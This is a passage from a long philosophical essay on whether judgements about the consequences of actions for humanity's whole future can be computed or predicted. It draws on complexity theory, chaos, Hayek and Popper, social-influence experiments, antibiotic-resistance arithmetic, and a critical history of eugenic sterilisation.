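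Suppose the ministry chooses between nets and spraying each year for ten years, and each year's report is either good or bad. A plan must pick one of the two options in each of 1,023 situations, so there are about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ plans. The ministry can avoid comparing them all by starting from the last year and working backwards. This means following about a million histories of acts and reports over ten years, but about 10³⁰ over fifty.

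Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning of this kind over a finite period is PSPACE-complete. A computer doesn't need much memory, because it can follow one history at a time and then discard most of it, but following them all takes far too long. The problem would be much easier if the ministry could see the true state of the world, because it could then ignore how the world got there, and the work would be polynomial in the number of states. That could still be a lot of work, because a hundred yes-or-no facts about the world already make about 10³⁰ states.

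Stenseke also describes a kindergarten manager who has fewer babysitters than children. A child left alone may get into mischief, and the manager learns about a child's mood only while a babysitter is attending to that child. A charity with fewer inspectors than districts faces much the same problem. In the general form of this problem, the *restless bandit*, even deciding whether the best possible reward is above zero is PSPACE-hard, so no tractable method can be expected to always come close to the best reward.

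### What an unlimited horizon means

These ministries plan for a fixed number of years, but a species-level judgement covers all of humanity's future, which has no known end date. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) covers agents that act over an infinite or indefinite period with only probabilistic information about the state of the world. No computer program can correctly determine, for every such problem, whether some plan has an expected value above a given figure.

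If we knew a final date, the problem would become decidable. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so we could ignore space settlement and stop the calculation then. This would help little in practice, because each extra year would still multiply the number of the ministry's histories by four.

A steady risk of extinction also limits how far ahead the calculation has to go. If the risk is 1% a century and the population stays the same size, only about two billionths of humanity's expected future lies more than 200,000 years ahead. A calculation that stopped there would get the total almost exactly right. It might still misjudge the donor's choice, because spending $4,000 on pandemics changes the total by only about seven parts in 10¹⁵. The calculation would have to cover about 325,000 years before the part left out was smaller than that. Discounting future welfare would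 let it stop earlier, but Greaves and MacAskill give future lives the same weight as present ones and think the risk of extinction may fall.

Looking less far ahead also reduces the work, but it can reverse the verdict. Kanwal and colleagues give the example of a five-person social network made up of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector, and sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly. The score measures polarisation and disagreement, and the best possible score is zero.

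| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Looking ten steps ahead is enough to get the right answer here. But a moderator who has looked only two steps ahead cannot tell that looking eight steps further would change the answer.

Undecidability is also a weaker obstacle than it may sound, because it means only that no single method works for every problem. Particular problems may still be easy. If one policy would certainly kill everyone and another would certainly lead to a good future, people can see which is better despite the theorem.

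The choice between survival and total welfare as the standard also affects whether the calculation is possible in principle. *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* considers plans that keep some condition true for ever, partly because maximising expected reward over an infinite period is undecidable. If the condition is that humanity survives, a computer could in principle determine whether some plan guarantees it, but no real plan does. The problem of whether some plan gives humanity a high enough probability of survival is also undecidable.

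### Other people who plan

The discussion so far has assumed that only one agent is planning, but governments and charities plan too, and each tries to anticipate what the others will do. If a charity supplies mosquito nets, the government may spend its own malaria budget on something else. A charity that expects this may decide to pay for something the government would never fund.

Game theorists often analyse such situations by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, provided that players can choose at random, but his proof doesn't give a quick way to find it. Finding one is in general complete for a class called PPAD, which contains problems where a solution certainly exists but may be very hard to find. A typical example is finding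 the end of a one-way path through an enormous building. The path never branches or returns to an earlier room, so it must end somewhere, but you may have to walk through exponentially many rooms to get there. Being PPAD-complete is weaker evidence of difficulty than being NP-hard, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium in general.

A moral planner would also want a good equilibrium, not just any equilibrium. Finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, and Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved that even approximating it is hard. Planning can be harder still for people who share a goal but have different information, such as aid workers in separate districts who can't communicate with each other. In general, this problem is NEXP-hard, and the class NEXP is known to contain problems that no computer can solve in polynomial time. Unlike most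 of the results above, this one doesn't depend on the unproved belief that P and NP are different.

A consequentialist may not need to find an equilibrium. The consequences depend on what governments will actually do, and if no computer can find the equilibrium, the governments have probably not found it either. Stenseke cites a study in which Colin Camerer and colleagues used data from many games to estimate that people take only about one and a half steps when reasoning about what others expect. Predicting people like this may require less computing than predicting perfect reasoners, though it requires more knowledge of psychology.

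Having less computing power can even lead to better results. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players do better if both cooperate than if both betray each other, but whatever one does, the other gains by betraying. If they know they will play exactly a hundred rounds, perfect reasoners will betray each other in the last round, since no later round is left for punishment. They then have no reason to cooperate in the second-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players whose memories are too small to count the rounds can sustain cooperation.

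### Whether following rules is easier

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether a deontologist can avoid these calculations by following moral rules. Reynolds, in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (2005), put consequentialism and deontology in equivalent complexity classes and found only hedonism easier. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022), report that both theories needed exponential time in Reynolds's worst case. They think this conflicts with a later analysis in which deontology needed far less computation.

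That analysis is by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. They give the computer a finished plan and ask whether it is permissible. They assign a number for moral value to each act in itself and to each fact about the final result. In their model of the trolley problem, pulling a lever to divert the trolley from five people towards one is neutral, but pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley has a value of −1. The deontological rule therefore permits pulling the lever and forbids pushing the man. The utilitarian rule permits both, because five people survive and one dies.

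| Principle | What the computer has to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No act is wrong in itself | Each act in the plan | Linear |
| Do no harm | Every way of leaving out some of the acts | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Every way of removing an effect, to see whether a harm was a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law of robotics | Every other plan that might have avoided a harm | PSPACE-complete |
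| Utilitarianism | Every result that any plan could reach | PSPACE-complete |

(A problem is in *co-NP* if a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Here it might be a way of leaving out part of the plan that would have avoided a harm.)

Lindner and colleagues prove that the utilitarian check is so hard by adding two buttons to an arbitrary planning puzzle. Each button is worth one point, and nothing else has any value. Anyone can press the first, but the second works only after somebody has solved the puzzle. The plan "press the first button" is right by utilitarian standards only if the puzzle has no solution, because otherwise a better plan would score two points. So even to check this plan of a single act, the computer has to find out whether the puzzle can be solved, which is PSPACE-complete.

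The table also shows that not every rule is easy to check. A ten-act plan has 1,024 possible sets of acts to leave out, counting the empty set, so "do no harm" can be hard to check even though it may sound simpler than maximising welfare. Checking is easy only when the rule concerns the acts themselves and somebody has already settled which acts are wrong. A utilitarian with a list of the right acts could check a plan just as quickly.

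The disagreement with Reynolds is probably at least partly about what the computer has to do. Lindner and colleagues ask it to check a plan when the moral value of each act is already known. Reynolds defined a condition that each theory's evaluations must satisfy and analysed the time needed to meet it. Finding a plan can be hard even when checking one is easy. Someone who wants to save a child without doing anything wrong has to find a series of permissible acts that achieves this, which is PSPACE-complete in general, just like planning without moral rules. If the rules only forbid things, a deontologist can always do nothing, but a duty to rescue would rule that out.

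Rules may still make the search much shorter, which Kanwal and colleagues treat as the main computational advantage of deontology. If a planner has ten options at each of ten steps, and rules forbid half the options at each step, the number of possible sequences falls from ten billion to just under ten million. But the number still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the rules may exclude the best sequence.

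### The cost of choosing the rules

Stenseke points out that a machine with a complete list of situations and the right act for each could act correctly in a single step. But if thirty yes-or-no facts about a situation could matter, the list would need over a billion entries. The machine would also have to recognise which situation it was in, and each act on the list would have to be right in every situation of that kind. Human laws can be short partly because people mostly agree about what they mean, and judges deal with the cases where they don't.

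Somebody also has to decide which rules go on the list. If the rules are justified by their consequences for everyone, as rule utilitarians think, then choosing them requires the original calculation. Twenty possible rules can be combined into more than a million moral codes, and a rule may do good only in combination with others. The best code might depend on how people would live under it for thousands of years. But this work has to be done only once, and billions of people can then use the results.

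Stenseke and Balkenius tested how much work stored rules can save. They created ten artificial situations in which each act had a fixed value between −40 and +40, and compared three programs over 300 decisions. The first tried every act in a situation, then compared all the results each time that situation came up again. The second chose the first act that was good enough, which was faster but gave worse results. The third tried every act and then stored the best one as a rule. It did as well as the first program with a twentieth of the work.

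The program's learning is a good model of how people learn not to touch a hot stove, because the same situations kept recurring and the program was given the full value of each act immediately, but it is a poor model of how anyone could learn which rules are best for the species. The people who choose a rule die before its effects on later centuries appear, and nobody can return to the same point in history to try a different rule.

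Non-consequentialists can justify rules with less calculation. Scanlon's contractualism compares individual complaints without adding them up. With ten possible principles and eight billion people, there are 80 billion complaints, and finding the strongest one against each principle takes only one pass through them. But a principle's burden on someone often depends on what would happen if people generally accepted it, so a contractualist still has to make some predictions, while Kant's case against the lying promise needs hardly any.

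## The argument that societies and technologies cannot be predicted

Contractualists and consequentialists both need forecasts of how societies will change, and critics doubt that anyone can make them, no matter how fast the computer is. They give four reasons. Small errors may grow until they ruin the forecast. Much of the relevant knowledge belongs to people who can't easily pass it on. Nobody can foresee what later generations will discover, and people change what they do when they hear a forecast. These reasons rule out different kinds of prediction, and judging an action by its consequences for the species doesn't require every kind.

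### Chaos

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to re-examine part of a weather simulation, so he restarted it from the middle, typing in numbers from a printout. The computer had stored one of them as 0.506127, but the printout gave only 0.506. The new run followed the old one at first. Then the difference between them doubled about every four simulated days, and during the second month the two runs stopped resembling each other at all.

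A one-line formula can do the same thing. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1 and keep replacing it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). This is a version of the *logistic map*, which biologists use as a crude model of an animal population. Here are two runs that start a millionth apart:

| Steps | Starting at 0.3 | Starting at 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
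| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

The gap roughly doubles at each step, on average, until it reaches its maximum, so better measurement helps as little as it did with the dial machine.

Systems this sensitive to their starting point are *chaotic*. Some systems with feedback are not. If we change the 4 in the formula to 2.8, every starting value between 0 and 1 leads to about 0.643, so errors shrink instead of growing. Societies contain chaotic parts, since weather affects harvests and a few seconds can change who is conceived. But nobody has equations for a whole society, so nobody can check which of its features are chaotic.

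The weather seems to have a harder limit than the formula does. Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster in small eddies than in large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last, and no improvement can extend it past a fixed limit. Meteorologists usually put that limit at about two weeks.

Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged that figure in 2025 using GraphCast, a machine-learning model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. They adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts fitted the later weather. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts stayed useful for over thirty days. But nobody could have made these adjustments at the time, because they depend on the later weather. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather,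 the error fell by 21% at most, so part of the improvement came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. Tobias Selz and George Craig had found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the fast early growth of very small errors. The atmosphere can therefore look more predictable in such a model than it is. Machine learning has improved forecasts inside the two-week limit, but these experiments don't show that anyone can forecast beyond it.

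Chaos is probably the least troubling of these obstacles for someone who maximises expected value, because it mostly produces what Greaves calls simple cases. If the donor's ignorance were all of this kind, the expected value of the nets would still equal their benefit to the child.

### Systems that have to be run

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no way of finding out what they will do is much quicker than working through every step. By contrast, for a single planet orbiting a star, a formula gives its position a thousand years from now without calculating its position on each day in between.

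This is different from chaos. The logistic map above is chaotic, but it has a shortcut. If the starting value is sin²*θ*, the value after *n* steps is sin²(2ⁿ*θ*), so someone who knew the starting value exactly could calculate any later value directly.

Rule 110 has the opposite combination. It is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours'. The cell turns white if all three match or if only the left-hand one is black. Otherwise it turns black. Every cell is exactly black or white, so there is no measurement error. Yet Matthew Cook proved that, with a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. A shortcut that worked for every starting row would therefore be a shortcut for every computation.

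Nobody has proved that a society as a whole is irreducible, since a proof would need exact rules to start from. Wolfram's claim that nearly all complicated-looking systems are irreducible is a conjecture. A limited version of the claim is easy to accept for societies, because a complete forecast of next year would have to include the output of every program people will run. But hardly anyone needs a complete forecast. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that large-scale features of some irreducible systems, including one that can carry out any computation, follow simpler rules that ignore the details. Theorems about cellular automata cannot settle whether the morally important features of society also follow simpler rules.

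### Knowledge that nobody can collect

In the 1930s, economists such as Oskar Lange argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that this assumes the main problem is already solved. Planning would be a matter of pure logic if one mind had all the facts, but they exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by using such knowledge to fill ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Officials who compile statistics have to group together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a particular decision.

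A nurse in a malarial district may similarly know which families use their nets for fishing and which road floods in May, but never have written it down. A faster computer would not help a distant planner who lacks this knowledge. Stenseke could give his imaginary computer an oracle, but a real ministry has to ask the nurse, who may not know which facts are worth mentioning.

Hayek thought prices mostly solve the problem for an economy. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of people use less of it without knowing why. Prices help much less with the future of the species, because they reflect what living people are able and willing to pay, and somebody born in 2300 can't bid for anything today. Hayek's argument is a good reason to let people in the district decide how to distribute nets, but no reason to think they know more than the donor about the year 3000.

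Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that sufficiently powerful AI would weaken Hayek's case in two ways. It could turn unspoken local knowledge into data that a company's headquarters can copy, and it could let headquarters process far more of that data at once. In their model, local managers should own the equipment they use as long as only they can have the knowledge that goes with it. Once that knowledge can move, the answer depends on three things:

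- λ, which is how many times more a manager's investment yields when headquarters directs everything together
- α, the fraction of the ordinary yield that a manager could get without headquarters
- how many of the *N* local businesses headquarters can handle, which we can call *K*

Central ownership is then sure to be more productive if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can handle only 20 of them, coordination has to multiply the yield by more than 6.0 for the condition to hold. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, a multiplier above about 1.2 is enough.

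Their early evidence is mostly about older technology. In the 1980s, for example, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Single-shop businesses' share of US retail sales and employment also fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007, although computers are only one possible reason.

The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the knowledge could just as well move in the other direction. Much of a franchise's unspoken expertise is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, and a café owner with good AI might no longer need it. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about planned economies. Relying on AI for local decisions may also reduce shared knowledge. In the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*,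 people who work out what to do in their own situation add a little to what everyone knows, and AI recommendations replace that effort.

Hayek wrote that the facts a planner needs "can never be so given". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do seem right that this is too strong a claim about knowledge that people already use. Clinic records, phone data and conversations could supply part of what the nurse knows. Managers at a company's headquarters mainly want to know what will sell, and they soon find out if they were wrong. But someone judging an act by its effects on the species also needs facts about people who don't exist yet, and some of those facts depend on discoveries nobody has made.

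### What later generations will discover

Karl Popper made this last point into an argument against *historicism*, his name for the view that scientific laws let us predict the course of history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
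3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.

The second step applies directly to technology. Anyone who could have said in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would already have been inventing it. Similarly, the value of an extra net factory in 2060 depends on whether someone has found a cheap, lasting vaccine by then, and the donor can't know what is in the vaccine before someone develops it.

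Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. A professor might tell students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The reason is correct, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer. But Popper also argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results. He inferred that a society can't scientifically predict its own future knowledge either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains.

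Even if Popper was right about this, we can often predict that people will learn something without knowing it ourselves. Somebody will very probably calculate more digits of π than the current record, although nobody can say what the new digits will be. Mises Wire mentions people in the early twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to build a set. The donor doesn't need the formula for a vaccine, only a rough probability that malaria will still be killing children in 2060. The argument is more damaging when nobody has imagined the invention. This is DiGiovanni's problem of unawareness, and it gets worse the further ahead one looks.

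Popper thought some social prediction was possible. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he says his argument applies only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence events. He thought economists could test theories by predicting what would happen under certain conditions. Unconditional forecasts, such as the date of an eclipse, are possible because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, which societies are not.

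Popper therefore favoured what he called piecemeal social engineering, changing one thing at a time, watching for unintended effects and correcting them. He also thought governments should aim to reduce misery rather than increase happiness. The piecemeal approach is sensible for the nets' effect on mosquitoes, since resistance to an insecticide shows up within years and a charity can switch to another. It doesn't help with effects that first appear in three hundred years.

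### People who react to the forecast

People who hear a forecast about themselves may act in ways that make it wrong, whereas announcing an eclipse has no effect on whether it happens. Suppose a health ministry announces that *f*% of households in a district will get malaria this season. The higher the figure, the more families hang up their mosquito nets, so the percentage that get malaria is 30 − *f*/2. An announcement of 30% then leads to 15% getting malaria, and an announcement of 10% leads to 25%.

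The ministry can still get it right by announcing 20%, since 30 − 10 = 20. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that a public forecast can come true if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in behaviour. If people react suddenly, an accurate public forecast may be impossible. Suppose 30% of households get malaria without nets and 10% with them, and everybody uses nets if the forecast is above 20%, but nobody does otherwise. Any announcement up to 20% leads to 30%, and any higher one leads to 10%, so no announcement comes true. An official who understood the reaction could still make a correct forecast by keeping it secret.

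People react to policies too. If a ministry announces free nets for next year, families may stop buying them this year, and a forecast based on past sales will fail. Robert Lucas made this criticism of economic models in 1976. Anyone who forecasts the effects of a policy therefore needs to understand what people expect, not just what they did under the old policy. This is less of a problem for a single donor than for a government, because hardly anybody changes their plans because of a gift of a few thousand dollars.

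### The same songs in eight worlds

People also react to each other, which could make history unpredictable even if everyone's tastes were known. This is hard to test because history happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by building a website where history could happen several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to hear, rate and download.

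Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds". Every song started with no downloads, and people saw only the downloads from their own world. The experiment had two versions, each with about 700 people in every world and about 1,400 in the group that saw no download counts. The songs appeared in random order in the first version and in order of popularity in the second.

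In the second version, participants had almost a 50% chance of listening to the song that was then most popular, and about a 5% chance of listening to one in the middle of the ranking. Small early leads therefore tended to grow. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, Watts gives the example of the song "Lockdown", which ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

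In that example, each world produced only about 17 to 21 downloads per song, so chance alone would have changed the order of songs in the middle of the ranking. Salganik and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly splitting the independent group in half at random and comparing the halves. The songs' market shares differed more between worlds than between halves, so social influence did make success less predictable.

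In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers showed 12,207 participants a reversed popularity ranking of songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered.

It is unclear how much of history works like this. The researchers expected influence to be stronger in real markets, where there are also critics and advertisements. Which religion or political movement spreads may well depend on a few early followers. Other things depend less on imitation, such as whether a net stops mosquitoes, although a family's decision to use its net may depend on the neighbours.

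### Whether ethics needs a new worldview

Vidal and Heylighen (2019), in *Ethics and Complexity*, conclude from considerations like these that standard ethical theories cannot handle social and technological change. They think these theories rest on a Newtonian picture of the world, with fixed laws and predictable results. Deontologists assume their rules are like laws of physics, and consequentialists assume they can predict the results of an act as astronomers predict the positions of planets. Neither assumption holds in a society of some eight billion people and many billions of machines.

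Vidal and Heylighen make three objections to consequentialism in particular: the consequences are unpredictable, the measure of what is good may change along the way, and checking every possible course of action would exhaust the computing resources of the universe. For the third objection, they cite a physical limit on computation due to Hans Bremermann. He estimated that a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10⁹³ bits. Ten options at each of 93 steps already give 10⁹³ possible sequences of actions.

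The first complaint is wrong about what consequentialists believe. A donor who maximises expected value already accepts that outcomes are uncertain, and Vidal and Heylighen allow that people can predict social matters statistically. The third applies only to the method of checking every sequence, and there are often better methods. But the second is a serious difficulty for anyone who looks far ahead. A consequentialist can say that welfare is always what matters and that only its sources change, but must still decide what counts as welfare for people, or machines, whose wants we may not understand.

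Their case against rules is weaker. They point out that a ban on pork may once have prevented disease and no longer does. This shows that a rule can stop serving its purpose, but the principle behind it, that people shouldn't make each other ill, still holds. Kant's case against borrowing money on a false promise also applies if the lender is a bank run by software for its depositors. Their argument is stronger when they say that nobody can imagine what would happen if everyone always followed some rule about a new technology.

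Vidal and Heylighen don't offer a replacement in the paper. They find virtue ethics easiest to fit with their worldview, but complain that it aims to improve people, not organisations or technologies. Pragmatists, who revise moral rules when the results are bad, have the most flexible theory, but Vidal and Heylighen ask how anyone would decide that a rule had failed, and worry that pragmatists would look only a short way ahead.

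### Averages

The usual reply is that aggregates can be predictable even when details are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Geneva on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Even the chaotic formula has stable averages. From almost any starting value, the number is below 0.25 for a third of the steps in the long run, although nobody can predict far ahead which steps those will be.

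Climate scientists can make some predictions about 2100 because they predict how averages shift when the atmosphere traps more heat, not the weather on each day. But the amount of heat depends on emissions, which depend on politics and on inventions nobody has made yet. The scientists therefore publish ranges of warming for different emissions paths. These are conditional predictions, of the kind Popper thought possible.

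Social averages may be less dependable than physical ones. Hayek thought economic totals are stable because people constantly adjust, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver, and not because random changes cancel out. If he was right, the stability could disappear when people can no longer adjust, for example in a war.

The music experiments also show that a social average can stay stable under one change but not another, so anyone relying on it has to know which changes affect it. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, repeated the second version with 2,930 mostly older participants. Downloads were about as unequally spread as before, but different songs did well. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight teenage worlds, but came fifth and sixth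 in the two new ones. By contrast, the change from the first version to the second, which put the songs in order of popularity, had hardly affected which ones did well on average, but had raised inequality from about 0.34 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means that every song gets the same number of downloads.

For the near future, the donor often needs only averages. A charity can estimate how many deaths ten thousand nets will prevent without knowing which children would have died. The far future is harder, because the donor wants to know how one gift changes the average centuries from now. If the average tends to recover from disturbances, the gift probably makes little lasting difference to it. If a small change can shift the average permanently, the gift might matter a great deal, but it may be very hard to tell whether it would raise or lower the average. Acts that change the underlying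 conditions are an exception, because they can have lasting effects that are predictable. Some of the carbon dioxide from a tonne of coal burned today will still be warming the planet in a thousand years, and we can know that without knowing who will be alive then.

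## Whether the verdict changes with the group that is counted

Whether a course of antibiotics does more good than harm sometimes depends on whether doctors count the patient, the ward or everybody. Antibiotic resistance builds up from billions of small contributions, as carbon dioxide does, and its effects spread around the world. Doctors can estimate those effects well enough to compare them with the benefit to the patient. The choice of group matters more in two other cases. Twentieth-century governments sterilised people by force for the supposed good of the species. In 2026 Nick Bostrom, who had earlier argued that utilitarians should care above all about preventing extinction, worked out when to build superintelligence if only people now alive count.

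### A course of antibiotics

An antibiotic kills sensitive bacteria, which gives the few resistant ones an advantage. For a patient with bacterial pneumonia, this drawback is small compared with the benefit of a treatment that may save their life. A patient with a cold gains nothing from an antibiotic, because viruses cause colds. *How externalities impact an evaluation of strategies to prevent antimicrobial resistance* reports that about 30% of oral antibiotic prescriptions from outpatient visits in the United States are inappropriate.

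Other patients on the ward may catch the resistant bacteria. *The Global Burden of Multidrug-Resistant Bacteria* puts the average hospital stay at 13 days longer for resistant infections than for treatable ones. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one course in 200 leads to an extra resistant infection on the ward. Each course then costs other patients 13/200 of a day in hospital, or about an hour and a half. (The true cost may be lower, since people who catch resistant infections are often sicker to begin with.)

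For the whole world, we can divide deaths by courses. The GRAM project, an international group that studies resistance, estimated in The Lancet in 2024 that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, meaning deaths that would not have happened if the drugs had worked. *Cost-effectiveness of biofire assay for respiratory infection testing* uses 40.1 billion daily doses a year, or about 8 billion five-day courses. This gives about one death per 7,000 courses. If each death takes away 30 years of life, each course takes about a day and a half from other people.

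That is the *average* harm. A doctor deciding whether to write one more prescription needs the *marginal* harm, the number of deaths that this prescription adds. The two differ for several reasons. Many resistant bacteria would survive even if doctors prescribed much less, because farmers also use antibiotics and dirty water spreads the bacteria. Prescriptions also cause deaths after a delay, so today's deaths result from earlier prescriptions. And a course of a last-resort drug may do far more harm than a course of ordinary penicillin.

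We can get from one to the other by asking how much deaths would fall if use fell slightly. If 10% fewer courses would mean 10% fewer deaths, the marginal harm equals the average. Otherwise it changes in proportion:

| Fall in deaths if use fell by 10% | Courses per additional death |
|---|---|
| 1% | 70,000 |
| 5% | 14,000 |
| 10% | 7,000 |
| 15% | 4,700 |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right for the world as a whole, but many decisions are the same whichever row is used. In the MORDOR trial, which Jeremy Keenan and colleagues published in 2018, health workers gave young children a dose of the antibiotic azithromycin twice a year, whether or not they were ill. In Niger, 22.5 children per thousand died each year with the drug and 27.5 without it, so about 400 doses saved a life. Even if each dose did as much harm as a full course in the worst row, the programme would save more than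 ten lives for each one lost. In Tanzania the rates were 5.4 and 5.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If taken at face value, it means that 20,000 doses saved one life. A Tanzanian parent would still have a slight reason to accept the drug, but a planner who counted everybody would refuse it in the bottom two rows and probably accept it in the top one.

Putting a price on the harm is less reliable. *Cost-effectiveness of biofire assay* estimates it at $357 per prescription, based on a forecast that resistance could cost the world economy $100 trillion over 35 years. *Enumerating the economic cost of antimicrobial resistance per antibiotic consumed* counts costs in Thailand and the United States for five kinds of bacteria, and adjusts for how far resistance depends on human use. For a drug that promotes resistance in all five, its figures add up to between $6 and $7 a course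 in either country. If a $100 test avoids one unnecessary prescription for every three patients, it prevents $119 of harm per patient on the first estimate and about $2 on the second. Most of that gap comes from using a long-range global forecast rather than recent national costs.

People can still roughly compute this judgement about the whole species, because it requires only averages over some decades. The calculation leaves out what the children saved in Niger, or their descendants, will do centuries later, which is as hard to foresee as in the bed-net case.

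### Sterilisation for the good of the species

Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilisation law in 1907. Officials in the United States later sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws, and officials in Germany sterilised about 400,000 under a 1933 law. Supporters often said they were acting for humanity. When the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a young woman called Carrie Buck in 1927, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that it was "better for all the world" if society stopped the "manifestly unfit" from having children.

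Many eugenicists thought that "feeble-mindedness", a label they put on all kinds of disability and misfortune, came from a single recessive gene. A recessive trait appears only in people who inherit the gene from both parents. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett showed in 1917 how slowly sterilisation would work even if the single-gene theory were true.

Let *q* be the gene's frequency, the fraction of all copies of the gene that are the recessive version. If people choose partners at random, a fraction *q*² of them have two recessive copies and show the trait. Another 2*q*(1 − *q*) have one copy and are healthy carriers. Now suppose nobody with the trait has children. The next generation inherits only from the others, and half the carriers' copies are recessive, so the new frequency is

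*q*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*²) = *q*/(1 + *q*).

Repeating this for *n* generations gives *q*/(1 + *nq*). If one person in 100 has the trait, *q* is 0.1. For the trait to fall to one in 1,000, *q* must fall to 0.0316, which takes 1/0.0316 − 1/0.1 ≈ 22 generations. Further progress is slower still:

| Trait falls from 1 in 100 to | Generations | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22 | 550 |
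| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 2,250 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 306 | 7,650 |

It takes so long because most copies of the gene are in carriers, whom nobody at the time could identify. When one person in 100 has the trait, only a tenth of the copies are in people who show it, and 81% of the children born with it have two unaffected parents.

The statistician R. A. Fisher, who supported eugenics, correctly noted in 1924 that the trait would fall most in the first generation, from 100 people in 10,000 to 83. The calculation refutes the promise that sterilisation would soon get rid of a rare recessive trait, but not the claim that it would make the trait less common. It also doesn't apply to a dominant gene that shows in everyone who has it. Sterilising all of those people before they had children would remove the gene in one generation, apart from new mutations.

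Counting more generations strengthens the numerical case for eugenics. Suppose one generation sterilises everyone with the trait and then the policy stops. For every million people, that means 10,000 operations and about 1,740 fewer people with the trait in the next generation. If we ignore mutation, the gene stays at its new frequency, so every later generation also has about 1,740 fewer. After six generations the policy has prevented more cases than it performed operations, and after a thousand it has prevented about 174 times as many. So if someone objects to eugenics only because it prevents too few cases per operation, their objection weakens as more generations are counted.

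Looking further ahead also makes it less likely that the trait will still matter. Phenylketonuria is a recessive condition that used to cause severe intellectual disability. In 1946 the geneticist Lionel Penrose calculated that eliminating the gene would mean sterilising the 1% of healthy people who carried it, assuming they could be identified. Within about twenty years, doctors were testing newborns and preventing most of the damage with a special diet. Officials who had counted a thousand generations of prevented disability as a benefit of sterilisation would have been wrong about nearly all of those generations.

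Even if the numbers had been favourable, the diagnosis accurate and no treatment possible, Carrie Buck would have had an operation forced on her for other people's benefit. Because persons are separate, benefits to later generations do not compensate her. It is also hard to say who benefits. Sterilisation prevents some children from being born without curing anyone, and the later population is made up of other people's children. On a strict person-affecting view, the children who are never born are not better off for it, so only the people who would have had to support them can gain.

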